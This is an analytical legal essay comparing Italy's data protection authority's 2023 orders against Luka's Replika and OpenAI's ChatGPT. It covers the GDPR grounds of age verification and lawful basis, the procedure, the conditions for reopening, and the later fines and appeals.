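# Italy's Replika order of February 2023 as a precedent for its ChatGPT ban

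## The two orders and how closely they match

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka Inc., a San Francisco company, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy who used its chatbot, Replika. On 30 March, the authority issued a very similar order against OpenAI over ChatGPT, and Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks. The ChatGPT order is much better known, but it repeated two main grounds of the Replika order: neither company checked its users' ages or, in the authority's view, had a valid legal basis for processing personal data. The authority later fined both companies, and in 2026 a Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine. Whether the Replika order counts as a precedent depends first on how closely the two texts match and how the authority treated the two companies afterwards.

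The authority is the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), which publishes under the name Garante Privacy. A four-member board, including a president, runs it. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the data protection law that applies in all European Union member states. The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller must tell people what it does with their data and have a lawful basis for doing it, meaning one of the six grounds in Article 6, such as consent, contract or legitimate interest.

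Article 58(2)(f) allows an authority to impose a temporary limitation, an order that a controller stop processing certain personal data during an investigation. The press called both Italian orders bans, which fairly describes their effect, but the Garante told neither company to switch off its chatbot. Luka and OpenAI each chose to comply by blocking access from Italy.

The Garante could act against OpenAI without waiting for any other country. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a main establishment in the EU answers mainly to the authority of that country, but OpenAI had no such establishment until 15 February 2024, according to *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025). Luka's position was less clear. In May 2023 it told the Garante that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, but the Garante kept the case. The EU had no AI law in force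 at the time. Its AI Act was still a proposal, and lawmakers disagreed over whether to class chatbots as high-risk, according to a commentary in Il Foglio (2023). The commentary also said that the Garante had reminded the public, with the ChatGPT order, that Europe already had rules for AI.

### What set off each order

Luka launched Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2017. Each user gets a "virtual friend" and can set it up as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor. Pollina and Coulter (2023), in *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, reported for Reuters that the app was free but earned about $2 million a month from extras such as voice chats. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* listed sexting among the paid features and described the app as based on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. In a letter to the Garante of 31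 March 2023, Luka called its models proprietary. Replika and ChatGPT had a technical ancestor in common, though the exact state of Replika's software that winter is unclear.

They had little else in common. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is a general-purpose chatbot with no assigned personality or relationship to the user. By March 2023 the free version ran on GPT-3.5 and the paid version on GPT-4. OpenAI later told the Garante that it had not expected so many users and had not aimed the service at Italy.

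The Replika order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), opens with detailed news reports of tests on the app, which had pointed to concrete risks for minors and emotionally fragile people. The Garante then ran its own checks and found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who openly said they were under age. It also cited reviews in the two main app stores, where users complained of sexually inappropriate content.

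The origin of the ChatGPT order is harder to pin down, because the Garante described it differently in different documents. On 20 March 2023 a bug caused ChatGPT to show some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. According to Chiara, it notified 440 affected users in Italy. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the Garante mentioned this leak when it announced the order on 31 March. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the final decision on OpenAI, traced the whole case back to news of the bug. In the order itself, the Garante did not mention the leak, and the only trigger it cited was "numerous media reports" on how ChatGPT operates.

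### The texts side by side

Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, signed both orders alone. He relied each time on Article 5(8) of Regulation 1/2000, which governs the Garante's organisation. The article lets the president take a decision that belongs to the board if the matter is too urgent for the board to meet in time. The board must then ratify the decision at its first available meeting, within thirty days. If it does not, the decision loses its effect from the moment the president adopted it.

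Each order took effect as soon as the company received it. Luka and OpenAI each had 20 days to report what they had done to comply and to offer any justification for the violations. Disobeying either order could bring criminal sanctions under Article 170 of the Italian privacy code and a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

The wording of the two orders is also similar. In the Garante's English version of the Replika order, the limitation covers all users in Italy because of "the lack of whatever age verification mechanism", together with the other violations. The same unidiomatic phrase appears in the English announcement of the ChatGPT order, which the German legal publisher Otto Schmidt reprinted as *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023). In an unofficial translation of the order itself, decision no. 112 of Garante Privacy (2023), the corresponding passage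 reads "in the absence of any mechanism for verifying the age of the users". Both orders also contain nearly the same sentence about children, describing them as exposed to replies wholly unsuited to their development and self-awareness.

In both cases, the Garante treated the company's failure to identify minors as a reason to stop it from processing adults' data too. The Garante did not explain why. Presumably it reasoned that a company that cannot tell children from adults cannot stop processing only the children's data.

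| | Replika order | ChatGPT order |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | No. 39, 2 February 2023 | No. 112, 30 March 2023 |
| Trigger in the text | Press tests and app store reviews | Press reports on how ChatGPT operates |
| GDPR articles in the list of violations | 5, 6, 8, 9, 25 | 5, 6, 8, 13, 25 |
| Whose data | Users in Italy | All data subjects in Italy, users or not |
| Only in this order | Emotional fragility, claims about mood, special categories of data | Training data, non-users, inaccurate output |
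| Board's ratification | No date in the Garante's later case history | 8 April 2023 |
| Decision to suspend, on conditions | 22 June 2023 | 11 April 2023 |

Each order lists five articles, and four are the same in both: Article 5 (the general principles of processing), Article 6 (lawful basis), Article 8 (children's consent to online services) and Article 25 (data protection by design and by default). Only the ChatGPT order lists Article 13, on the information a controller owes to the people whose data it collects, but in its reasoning for the Replika order the Garante found a breach of that article too. Article 9, which protects special categories of data, including data on health and on a person's sex life, is therefore the only provision the Garante invoked against Luka and not against OpenAI.

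The Garante cited Article 9 without any explanation, though the article might matter for an app that invites people to confide in a romantic partner. Luka answered in its letter of 31 March that it did not collect the data the article covers. It argued that users volunteered this data in conversation and, in doing so, gave their explicit consent.

The Replika order also covers the app's possible effects on its users. Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve one's mood, calm anxiety, manage stress and look for love. The Garante held that these features, because they act on a person's mood, could increase the risks to vulnerable users. This is an unusual concern for a data protection authority because it is about the effect of the conversation more than the handling of data. The ChatGPT order contains nothing like it apart from the sentence on unsuitable replies to children.

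The Garante raised issues against OpenAI that had no counterpart in its February order against Replika. It found no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data to train the algorithms behind ChatGPT. Much of that data came from the public internet and concerned people who had never used the service, and the Garante objected that neither they nor the users were told about it. It also found that ChatGPT's output did not always match the facts about the people concerned, which made the processing inaccurate. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) counts these as three of the order's four findings; the fourth is the missing age check.

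The ChatGPT order's wording reflects this wider reach. The Replika order covers the data of "users" in Italy, whereas the ChatGPT order covers the data of "data subjects", the GDPR's term for anyone whose data a controller processes. Read literally, the ChatGPT order required OpenAI to stop processing data on everyone in Italy, including any data about them in its training sets, which OpenAI could not achieve by blocking Italian visitors.

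Training data might have come up in the Replika case as well, because Luka used reactions and snippets from users' chats to improve its model. The Garante asked Luka about this in a request for information dated 6 April 2023. By then it had already made training central to the ChatGPT case, so on this point the ChatGPT order may well have influenced the Replika investigation.

The ChatGPT order is also less thoroughly reasoned than the Replika order. In February the Garante examined Luka's privacy policy and terms of service, cited their dates, and compared them with the age ratings in the app stores. In March it referred to a "verification" without describing it and found that OpenAI gave users no information. That finding was too broad, because OpenAI did have a privacy policy, although, as Chiara relates, it was only in English, was hard to find before signing up, and did not address non-users.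 By November 2024 the Garante described its original concern more carefully as the lack of a *suitable* notice.

### Urgency and ratification

An Italian lawyer immediately criticised the use of the president's emergency power, writing on a mailing list about internet policy that the reasons for such extraordinary urgency were unknown and appeared nowhere in the ChatGPT order. Another participant, who signed as Antonio (2023), replied that the reason was probably the leak of 20 March, because the Garante had mentioned it in its press release.

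The lawyer was right about the text. Stanzione wrote only that the preceding paragraphs satisfied the conditions of Article 5(8), and then quoted the rule. The leak does not explain the urgency very well either. It was ten days old by 30 March, OpenAI had fixed the bug on the day it identified it, and none of the order's four findings concerns data security or breach reporting. In its press release of 12 April, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante wrote that the reasons for urgency would fall away once OpenAI had met its demands on information, people's rights and lawful basis. On that account, the processing itself was the reason for urgency, but OpenAI had been running ChatGPT for four months without any of these measures, and the Garante did not explain why, at the end of March, it could no longer wait for a board meeting. The board held a videoconference with OpenAI's managers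 on 5 April, six days after the order, so its members were evidently not hard to assemble.

The Replika order uses exactly the same wording, also without explanation. The objection is weaker there because the preceding paragraphs describe a chatbot that gave unsuitable replies to users who had said they were minors, so a reader can infer why the order was urgent.

Any procedural defect in the ChatGPT order was short-lived, since the full board ratified it on 8 April, nine days after Stanzione signed it, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). All four members met that day in an extraordinary session to examine two documents from OpenAI, as AGI's *ChatGPT, il Garante inizia l'esame delle proposte di OpenAi* (2023) reported.

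The thirty days for ratifying the Replika order ran out on 4 March. The Garante's final decision on Luka, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), recounts the case without giving a ratification date, going straight from the president's order to the board's decision of 22 June. This is only weak evidence that the order lapsed, because the Garante's 2024 history of the OpenAI case also omits the ratification, which certainly took place. The board also suspended the Replika order in June, which would have made no sense if it had already lapsed. It seems very likely that the board ratified the order in time, but the date remains unconfirmed.

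### The way back

OpenAI moved quickly. It offered a meeting on 3 April, spoke with the board on 5 April and wrote on 6 and 7 April to promise cooperation and ask the Garante to revoke the limitation. On 11 April the board set out nine measures and agreed to suspend the limitation as soon as OpenAI had carried out seven of them, for which it had until 30 April. Those seven included:

- a notice explaining the use of personal data for training, addressed to non-users as well as users;
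- tools for people to object to that use, and to have false statements about themselves corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, erased;
- a new lawful basis for training on users' data;
- an age gate, that is, a sign-up step which turns away users below a set age on the strength of the age they declare.

The remaining two were a plan for stronger age verification, due by 31 May, and an information campaign in the Italian media, due by 15 May.

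On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had complied, and ChatGPT came back the same day, two days early, as Blitz Quotidiano's *ChatGpt è tornata di nuovo disponibile in Italia* noted. Compliance was incomplete, however. On correcting false output, OpenAI reported only that it was still researching the matter and that people could send requests by email or through a form. In May the Garante complained that OpenAI had gone ahead with the media campaign without first agreeing the content with it, but the service stayed open.

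Luka's case took far longer. On 3 March the company wrote that it had blocked Replika's app and website in Italy and was working on age checks and content moderation. On 31 March, the day the Garante announced the ChatGPT order, Luka asked the Garante to revoke the Replika order, and it asked again on 26 April. By then it had limited sexual conversations to people who were already active users on 1 February. After a hearing on 31 May, Luka offered in June to reopen in Italy with a free version and a paid version that would be romantic but not sexual.

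The board did not suspend the limitation until 22 June, and it again set conditions, six this time. These covered an updated privacy policy, an age gate with a waiting period to stop minors from entering another date of birth, ways for users to exercise their data rights, and plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users flag inappropriate replies.

Luka caused some of the delay by waiting eight weeks to ask for revocation, while OpenAI asked within eight days. But the Garante then took 83 days to answer Luka and less than a week to answer OpenAI. It had also sent Luka its first detailed questions on 6 April, nine weeks after the Replika order and two days after sending OpenAI a similar set. The dates suggest that the ChatGPT case prompted the Garante to return to Replika, although its workload or Luka's slower replies could also explain them. When Luka reported on 14 July that it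 had met all six conditions, it described Replika's reopening in Italy as still to come.

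## No age verification: the first shared ground

The Garante made an age gate a condition of both services' return, yet no article of the GDPR explicitly requires companies to check their users' ages, as OpenAI noted in its defence. Article 8 comes closest: where a company relies on a child's consent, it must make reasonable efforts to verify that a parent gave or authorised that consent. The Garante listed Article 8 in both 2023 orders but dropped it from both final decisions. Its case for age checks then rested on more general duties, an argument it set out most fully in its April 2025 decision on Luka.

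### How a missing check becomes a breach

Under the data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, a controller may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Luka told the Garante that it offered Replika only to adults, so it had no reason to hold data about children. Since nothing stopped children from signing up, the Garante concluded that Luka was systematically processing unnecessary data.

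Article 24 of the GDPR requires a controller to adopt technical and organisational measures that suit the risks of its processing, and to be able to demonstrate compliance with the regulation. Article 25(1) requires it to build such measures into the service from the design stage, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. The Garante concluded from the absence of any age check that Luka had never assessed the risks of minors using Replika and so had done nothing to reduce them. A company can breach both articles by lacking the necessary safeguards, even if no child has been harmed.

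The appeal to minimisation is slightly odd, because a company that checks ages has to collect more data about everyone. Replika asked for three pieces of information at sign-up, and adding an age check meant asking for a fourth. This hardly matters if the fourth is a date of birth, but it matters more when the check involves a passport or a photograph of the user's face, as OpenAI's eventually did.

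### Rules on paper and checks in practice

Luka's terms of service for Replika, last updated in September 2022, barred children under 13 and required anyone under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian. OpenAI's terms of 14 March 2023 set the same rules for ChatGPT. The Garante found that neither company enforced these rules at sign-up.

Luka's position on age was more confused. The two main app stores rated Replika for people over 17, the terms admitted thirteen-year-olds with a parent's permission, and the privacy policy mentioned only children under 13. In May 2023 Luka said that the minimum age was 18, that 17+ was the highest rating Apple allowed, and that COPPA, a US federal law on children's privacy, required the sentence about under-13s. The Garante recorded no explanation of the clause on parental permission.

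In the February order, Garante Privacy recorded that Replika did not block users even when they said they were minors. This is harder to excuse than not asking users their age at sign-up, because these users had already disclosed what an age check is meant to find out.

Luka disputed part of this, saying that Replika's mobile app already had an age gate for under-18s before the February order and that all adult content was behind a paywall. The Garante recorded the claim about the app but did not answer it directly, and in 2025 it repeated that there had been no age check of any kind. It never specified whether it had tested the app, the website or both, so each account may be true of a different version. When the Garante opened formal proceedings in February 2024, Luka filed no defence and asked for no hearing.

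The facts about ChatGPT were simpler. The order against OpenAI, Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), covers age in two short paragraphs. The Garante noted that OpenAI reserved the service for people aged 13 or over but did not verify anyone's age. OpenAI's privacy policy gave an email address for reporting that a child under 13 had provided personal data. The company argued that it had not aimed ChatGPT at minors and that it protected all users by other means. It had removed erotic and illegal material from the training text, filtered inputs and outputs, and asked outside experts to look for harmful replies.

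That defence points to a difference between the cases. The Garante had some evidence of harm from Replika in the press tests and app store reviews, and by 2025 it could also cite foreign press reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot, in cases that had reached the courts. In the OpenAI case, it asserted that ChatGPT could give children unsuitable replies but gave no example, either in the order or in the age findings of the final decision, though a general-purpose chatbot can certainly produce such text.

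### The age conditions for reopening

The Garante set Luka's conditions in June 2023 and OpenAI's in April.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who must stay out | Everyone under 18 | Under-13s, and under-18s without a parent's consent |
| Age gate | On every registration page | At first access for all users in Italy, including existing account holders |
| After a refusal | A cooling-off period, to stop minors from entering a different date of birth | No condition |
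| Stronger checks | A plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with language analysis | A plan for age verification by 31 May 2023, with a start by 30 September |
| Replies | A plan for letting users report inappropriate replies | No condition |

The conditions for ChatGPT were not quite consistent. In one point, Garante Privacy asked for an age gate that would turn away all minors based on their declared age. In the next, it asked for a plan that would admit 13- to 17-year-olds with a parent's consent. OpenAI followed the more lenient version. ChatGPT reopened with a gate that refused new users who gave an age under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm they had a parent's consent. Existing users had to make a similar declaration.

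OpenAI then had to find something stronger. On 31 May it sent the Garante a list of possibilities, which included an outside verifier, Italy's public digital identity system (SPID), artificial intelligence and credit card checks. The Garante declined to choose, replying that the decision was the company's responsibility. In September OpenAI hired Yoti, an age-verification company. After a short trial it settled on three methods for users in Italy, as Garante Privacy later recounted:

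- a selfie, from which Yoti's software estimates the user's age;
- a scan of an identity document;
- a request to authorise a payment of 30 pence on the user's own credit card.

Yoti passes OpenAI only the result and a session number. OpenAI put the absolute error of the selfie estimates at 1.79 years, which is too large to reliably tell a twelve-year-old from a thirteen-year-old.

Luka relied much more than OpenAI on what users declared. It enforced a 24-hour cooling-off period for minors it had refused by recognising their account details and placing a cookie in the browser. Users who said in conversation that they were under 18 would have to pass the age gate again. Only the paid "romantic" version would add an outside check, through the user's payment card. Luka's checks were weaker than OpenAI's even though its product was more troubling, partly because the Garante had demanded age-verification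 tools from OpenAI by a fixed date but had asked Luka only for a plan to develop "a process" for keeping minors out.

### The findings of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 the Garante found that OpenAI had breached Articles 24 and 25(1) because, on 30 March 2023, the company had no way to keep out children under 13 or to involve the parents of older children. Most of the reasoning concerns the parents. OpenAI's terms required their permission, partly to make the contract with a teenager valid, but without a check the company could not show that any parent had given it.

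The Garante did not accuse OpenAI of breaching Article 5(1)(c) by failing to check ages, and it did not explain why. The minimisation argument would have applied to children under 13, because OpenAI excluded them, just as Luka said it excluded all minors.

In April 2025, the Garante found that Luka had breached all three articles. It justified the additional finding by the gravity of the case, since the unnecessary data concerned vulnerable people, some possibly under 13, and the conversations were highly sensitive. The finding also depended on accepting Luka's statement that Replika was for adults only. That statement helped Luka on Article 8, because the Garante reasoned that a company need not identify a lawful basis for processing it is not supposed to carry out, but it also exposed Luka to the charge of collecting data it did not need. Article 8 did not apply to OpenAI for a different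 reason: the company relied on a contract with its users, not on their consent. If the Garante had gone by the September 2022 terms, which it had quoted in its order, the two cases would have looked almost alike.

The Garante also tested Replika's new age checks and found them wanting in 2025:

- After signing up, a user could change the date of birth in the profile without any check. A child who had lied to get in could enter his or her real age and keep using the app.
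- The 24-hour cooling-off period did not work in a private browser window. After a refusal, a user could register with a different email address, even one that did not exist.
- Language analysis reacted only when a user stated unambiguously that he or she was under 18, and the app then merely asked the user to confirm being an adult.

The Garante gave Luka thirty days to correct these faults. Its complaint about language analysis went further than its earlier demands, since in June 2023 it had mentioned such analysis only as a possible addition to Luka's plan. It credited Luka with a button for flagging inappropriate conversations, but could not tell what happened after a user pressed it.

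OpenAI challenged the finding against it in the seventh of its ten grounds of appeal, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026). The court annulled the whole decision on jurisdiction and did not examine the substance of any alleged breach, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm notes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Luka has also appealed, according to a note on the Garante's published decision.

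### Could anyone check ages properly?

The main objection to the age ground is that no one had yet found a satisfactory way to verify minors' ages online. Scudiero (2023) raised it in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, published in Il Foglio the day after the Garante announced the ChatGPT order. Using the Garante's 2021 order against TikTok as an example, he also argued that the demand was paradoxical, because a company that wants stronger checks may need more artificial intelligence. It would have to monitor how people behave, build a model of how young users behave, and compare each user with that model. That means gathering more personal data, and the software will sometimes mistake an adult for a child.

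OpenAI raised a legal version of the same objection. In May 2023 it told the Garante that Europe had no shared position on age verification. In its 2024 defence it added that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required a company to have an age verification mechanism, and that it had complied with the Garante's age conditions voluntarily.

The Garante gave both companies practically the same answer. It accepted that no common standard could guarantee an effective check and that the European debate was still open, but held that neither fact released a company from its duties. However, its description of those duties changed. In its January 2024 notice to OpenAI, the main duty was to reduce the risks to minors through reasonable effort and with the technology available. In the final decisions, it referred instead to a duty to verify that users were legally able to enter into a contract. The earlier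 version answers the objection better, because Article 25 ties a company's duty to the state of the art and the cost, and a company can make a reasonable effort without a perfect method.

This answer seems right when a company checks nothing. A date-of-birth field is easy to add, and OpenAI added one within a month of the order. The objection is stronger when it concerns how much checking is enough. The Garante let ChatGPT reopen with a gate based on declared age, then found fault with Replika's gate two years later. Some of Replika's faults were plainly avoidable, above all the editable date of birth. The private-window problem is harder to fix, because any gate that depends on a typed date and a browser cookie will fail against a child who lies the first time or is willing to try twice. The Garante did not specify whether a repaired age gate would satisfy Articles 24 and 25, or whether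 Luka would need to inspect documents or faces, as Yoti does for OpenAI.

By 2026 age verification was an established line of work for the Garante, which listed it in its review of 2025 alongside aggressive telemarketing and the protection of health data (Garante Privacy, 2026). European law had also become more favourable to age checks in at least one field. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may require pornographic sites to verify their users' ages, according to the Italian legal review *Osservatorio* (2026). That ruling concerns what governments may demand of such sites and does not establish which method a chatbot company could use to satisfy the GDPR.

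## No lawful basis: the second shared ground

The Garante cited Article 6 of the GDPR in both orders, but for different reasons. It objected that Replika's privacy policy did not make clear which lawful basis Luka was relying on. Against OpenAI, it claimed that no lawful basis supported the mass collection of personal data to train ChatGPT's models. Luka could meet the objection by choosing a basis for each operation and rewriting its policy. If the claim against OpenAI was right, rewriting the policy would not fix the problem, and the company would have to stop training on the data.

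### The argument against Luka

In the Replika order, Garante Privacy found that the privacy policy of July 2022 disclosed nothing about the essential elements of the processing, particularly the use of children's data. It concluded that the lawful basis for Replika's various operations was impossible to identify. It also ruled out performance of a contract as a basis for processing minors' data. Article 6(1)(b) lets a company process the data it needs to perform a contract with the person concerned, but minors in Italy lack the legal capacity to enter into a contract for a service like Replika, which involves handing over a substantial amount of personal data.

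The first step is weaker than it looks because a company can have a lawful basis without disclosing it. Failing to disclose it breaches the duty to inform people but does not automatically make the processing unlawful. Luka's policy also gave some grounds, stating that the company processed data only where this was necessary to provide the service, where the user had consented, or where data protection law otherwise authorised it. Garante Privacy quoted this passage in 2025 and made the better objection that Luka had not tied any of these grounds to a particular operation, so nobody could judge whether the ground was suitable. The reference to other authorisation was almost meaningless, since it could cover any lawful processing.

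The second step depends on the limits of an exception in Italian law that lets minors conclude small everyday contracts. In Orlando and Imbruglia's *Diritto e nuove tecnologie* (2023), a digest of recent legal developments, the contributor Ilaria Garaci explained that Replika falls outside the exception because of the amount of data its users give up. She added that Article 8, on children's consent, did not apply either, because Luka did not offer the service to minors. The Garante took the same view two years later.

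### How far it carries over to ChatGPT

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued guidelines on contract as a lawful basis in 2019. A company that relies on this basis should be able to show three things:

- a contract exists;
- it is valid under national contract law;
- the processing is objectively necessary to perform it.

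The Garante's point about minors concerns whether a contract is valid, but most people in ChatGPT's training data, including adults, had no contract with OpenAI at all. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It also said that it could not exclude all personal information in advance, because the model needed some of it to learn how language works.

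The argument from the privacy policy applies somewhat better to ChatGPT. OpenAI's policy covered only its users, and in 2024 the Garante treated the omission of training as further evidence that the company had not settled on a lawful basis. But this omission cannot prove the Garante's March 2023 claim that no lawful basis was available.

ChatGPT's users do have a contract with OpenAI, but the difficulty is whether training on their conversations is necessary to perform it. In its decision of 11 April 2023, Garante Privacy told OpenAI to remove every reference to contract as a basis for training on users' data and to rely instead on consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f), allows processing that a company needs for a genuine purpose of its own, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh that purpose.

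The Garante did not explain why it excluded contract as a legal basis, but it probably had the recent Meta cases in mind. According to Orlando and Imbruglia's digest, the EDPB decided in December 2022 that Meta could not rely on contract for behavioural advertising on Facebook and Instagram. People join Facebook to communicate with others, and the advertising is not objectively necessary for that. The board also rejected contract as a basis for WhatsApp's use of data to improve its service, the purpose closest to training a chatbot. This reasoning does not concern minors and did not come from the Replika order.

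The argument about minors applies to ChatGPT's users aged 13 to 17. But the Garante did not cite minors' incapacity to contract in its findings in March 2023, and in April it agreed to let these users in with a parent's consent.

### Must ChatGPT's users be 18?

Orlando (2023), an Italian law professor, took the argument further than the Garante did. In the editorial *I lividi dei minorenni sparring partners di ChatGPT*, written after the service reopened in Italy, Orlando argued that ChatGPT's users are contracting parties and must therefore be at least 18.

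Orlando first had to show that using a free chatbot involves a contract. Before the launch, OpenAI paid people to train its algorithms. Afterwards, users did some of this work by chatting, and OpenAI gave them access to the service in return. Each side therefore gave the other something of economic value. Orlando called this a "User-Training Agreement" or, borrowing from boxing, a "User-Sparring Agreement". His conclusion still holds for users who switch off training, because they still have a contract for the service.

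He then had to show that this is not one of the small everyday contracts open to minors. He argued that it is significant because ChatGPT can interfere with children's education. A child who relies on it to summarise texts or write compositions may not develop the critical ability to do these things alone, a kind of harm he calls "bruises" (*lividi*) in his title.

Finally, he dismissed parental permission as a solution. Article 8(3) of the GDPR expressly preserves national rules on the validity of contracts with children. He wrote that Italian contract law still applied, whatever the Garante accepted under data protection law.

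Orlando is right about Article 8(3), but this does not establish a minimum age of 18. Under the Italian civil code, a minor's contract is voidable, so it generally remains valid until a court annuls it at the request of someone entitled to challenge it. Parents can also conclude contracts on a child's behalf, and Orlando did not explain why a parent's genuine agreement would not be enough. His claim about education is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it. The amount of personal data involved, which was the Garante's reason in the Replika case, would have been a firmer basis for his argument.

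The editorial does expose an inconsistency in the Garante's position. In February 2023 the Garante ruled out contracts with minors for Replika, even though Luka's terms required a parent's permission. In its 2024 decision on OpenAI, it objected only that the company had no means of checking whether parents had agreed, which implies that their agreement could make the contract valid. Replika's sexual content might justify a stricter approach, but the Garante did not give that as its reason.

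### What the companies claimed afterwards

OpenAI first answered in a letter of 6 April 2023 that referred to both legitimate interest and contract, which the Garante later took as a sign that the company had not thought the matter through. By 28 April, OpenAI had settled on contract for providing the service and legitimate interest for training.

The Garante had already allowed for that answer. Its April demands included a tool for non-users to object to the use of their data for training. The GDPR's general right to object applies only to processing based on legitimate interest or a public task, and OpenAI was not performing a public task. So twelve days after finding no lawful basis for training, the Garante set conditions that made sense only if legitimate interest might be one, though it reserved its final judgment until the end of the investigation.

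The right to object is also an important safeguard for anyone whose data a company uses on this basis. ChatGPT's users had been able to opt out of training since the launch, first by contacting OpenAI's support staff and, from February 2023, through an online form. Non-users could not opt out until the Garante intervened. Orlando found the users' opt-out poorly designed even after the service reopened. Users had to click on their name, then on the settings, then on a button beside "data controls" to find the option, or else use a form whose introduction, in his view, was plainly meant to discourage them.

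Luka gave almost the same answer on 8 May, ten days after OpenAI. It relied on contract for what it called "Chatbot Interaction" and on legitimate interest for "Model Development". By then Luka could have read the Garante's demands to OpenAI, in which the regulator named the lawful bases it would consider for training. The Garante never made a similar demand of Luka. Its six conditions for Replika's return included an updated privacy policy but no change of lawful basis.

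For model development, Luka used users' reactions to messages (such as "love" or "offensive"), their ratings of conversations, and short snippets of chat for context. It then removed names, addresses and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets. Luka told the Garante that it did not use personal data to develop the model, yet it also claimed a lawful basis for doing so, probably because removing identifiers from a conversation is itself processing of personal data. It is also doubtful that the result was anonymous. In the OpenAI case, the Garante pointed out that de-identified data, unlike anonymous data, can be traced back to a person.

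### The final decisions

In November 2024, Garante Privacy found that OpenAI could not show it had identified a lawful basis for training before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By OpenAI's own account, it began its assessment of legitimate interest after the launch, on 11 January 2023, and finished a first draft on 24 February. OpenAI said that its privacy policy at launch had already named legitimate interest as the basis for improving the service. In its reasoning on Article 6, the Garante discussed only the policy's 14 March 2023 version, which it considered late and unclear.

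OpenAI's main defence was that the GDPR did not apply at launch. It had released ChatGPT as a research preview, and it argued that the law began to apply only once people in the EU discovered the service and started using it. The Garante answered that the law's application depends on the company's intention to offer a service, and OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use chatbot online for the whole world.

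This answer was convincing, but it narrowed the case. OpenAI had gathered the original training data before the launch, and it argued that European law did not yet apply to it then. In its January 2024 notice, the Garante had specifically complained that OpenAI had no lawful basis when it collected data from the internet. But in its final decision, the Garante treated the processing as starting with the launch, so it made no separate finding on the mass collection that had been central to the 2023 order.

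The April 2025 decision on Luka is similar. Garante Privacy found that by 2 February 2023 the company had not identified a lawful basis for each of its operations, including model development. Luka had produced a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks of its processing. The assessment distinguished conversations from model development and gave a basis for each, but it was undated and unsigned, so Luka could not use it to prove that it had chosen those bases in time. The assessment also cited legitimate interest without any of the reasoning needed to support it.

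In both final decisions, the Garante found that the company had failed to identify a lawful basis in time. A company can correct this for the future, and the Garante accepted that Luka had done so with its privacy policy of February 2024. Having no basis available would be far more serious, because the company would have to change the processing or stop it. The Garante claimed in 2023 that OpenAI had no basis available, but it did not establish such a claim in either final decision.

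It is debatable whether choosing a lawful basis late breaches Article 6. The article makes processing lawful if at least one of its six grounds applies, and does not explicitly require a company to record its choice beforehand. The Garante took that requirement from the EDPB's 2019 guidelines. In OpenAI's case it also relied on Article 5(2), which makes companies responsible for demonstrating that they comply. That provision fits the finding better, because OpenAI failed to prove that it complied.

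The Garante had also charged Luka under Articles 6, 7 and 8 over children's consent, but it dropped these charges once it accepted that Replika was for adults only. Luka had said that it should never have had children's data, and it thus avoided a finding on the lawful basis for processing that data. The Garante had first raised the validity of contracts with minors against Luka as a question of lawful basis, but in both final decisions it treated the issue only as part of the case on age checks.

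### What remained open

The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest was a suitable basis for training either chatbot. For OpenAI, it considered this a continuing matter and therefore one for the Irish authority, which had become the company's lead regulator in February 2024. It kept jurisdiction over the breach at launch by treating that breach as complete on 30 November 2022.

The Garante also kept the question about Luka, but put it into a separate inquiry. Garante privacy's *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025, announced that this inquiry had begun and would cover the whole life cycle of the system behind Replika. The Garante asked Luka what kinds of data it used, how it had assessed the risks, how it protected data while developing and training the model, and whether it had anonymised or pseudonymised any data.

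The Garante had not confirmed all the violations it alleged in February 2023, although the same press release stated that it had. Besides dropping the charges on children's consent, it had abandoned the allegation under Article 9, on special categories of data, before it brought formal charges in 2024. It therefore did not decide whether Luka had a valid ground for processing what users told a romantic chatbot about their health or sex lives.

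The EDPB addressed legitimate interest more directly in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested and the board adopted on 17 December 2024, between the two final decisions. The board accepted that legitimate interest can support both developing and using an AI model if the company passes three tests. Its interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real. It must need the personal data, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. This last test depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect and on safeguards such as filtering or a right to object.

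The opinion makes it hard to argue that training on data from the public web can never have a lawful basis. It does not clear OpenAI, because the board left individual cases to the national authorities. The Garante had already found that neither users nor non-users could reasonably have expected OpenAI to process their data as it did. That finding concerned transparency, but it would also count against the company in the balancing test. Replika's users at least knew they were talking to Luka's software, but their conversations were often intimate. Where these included special categories of data, legitimate interest would not be enough, since Article 9 requires a further ground such as explicit consent. The board did not examine that issue in the opinion.

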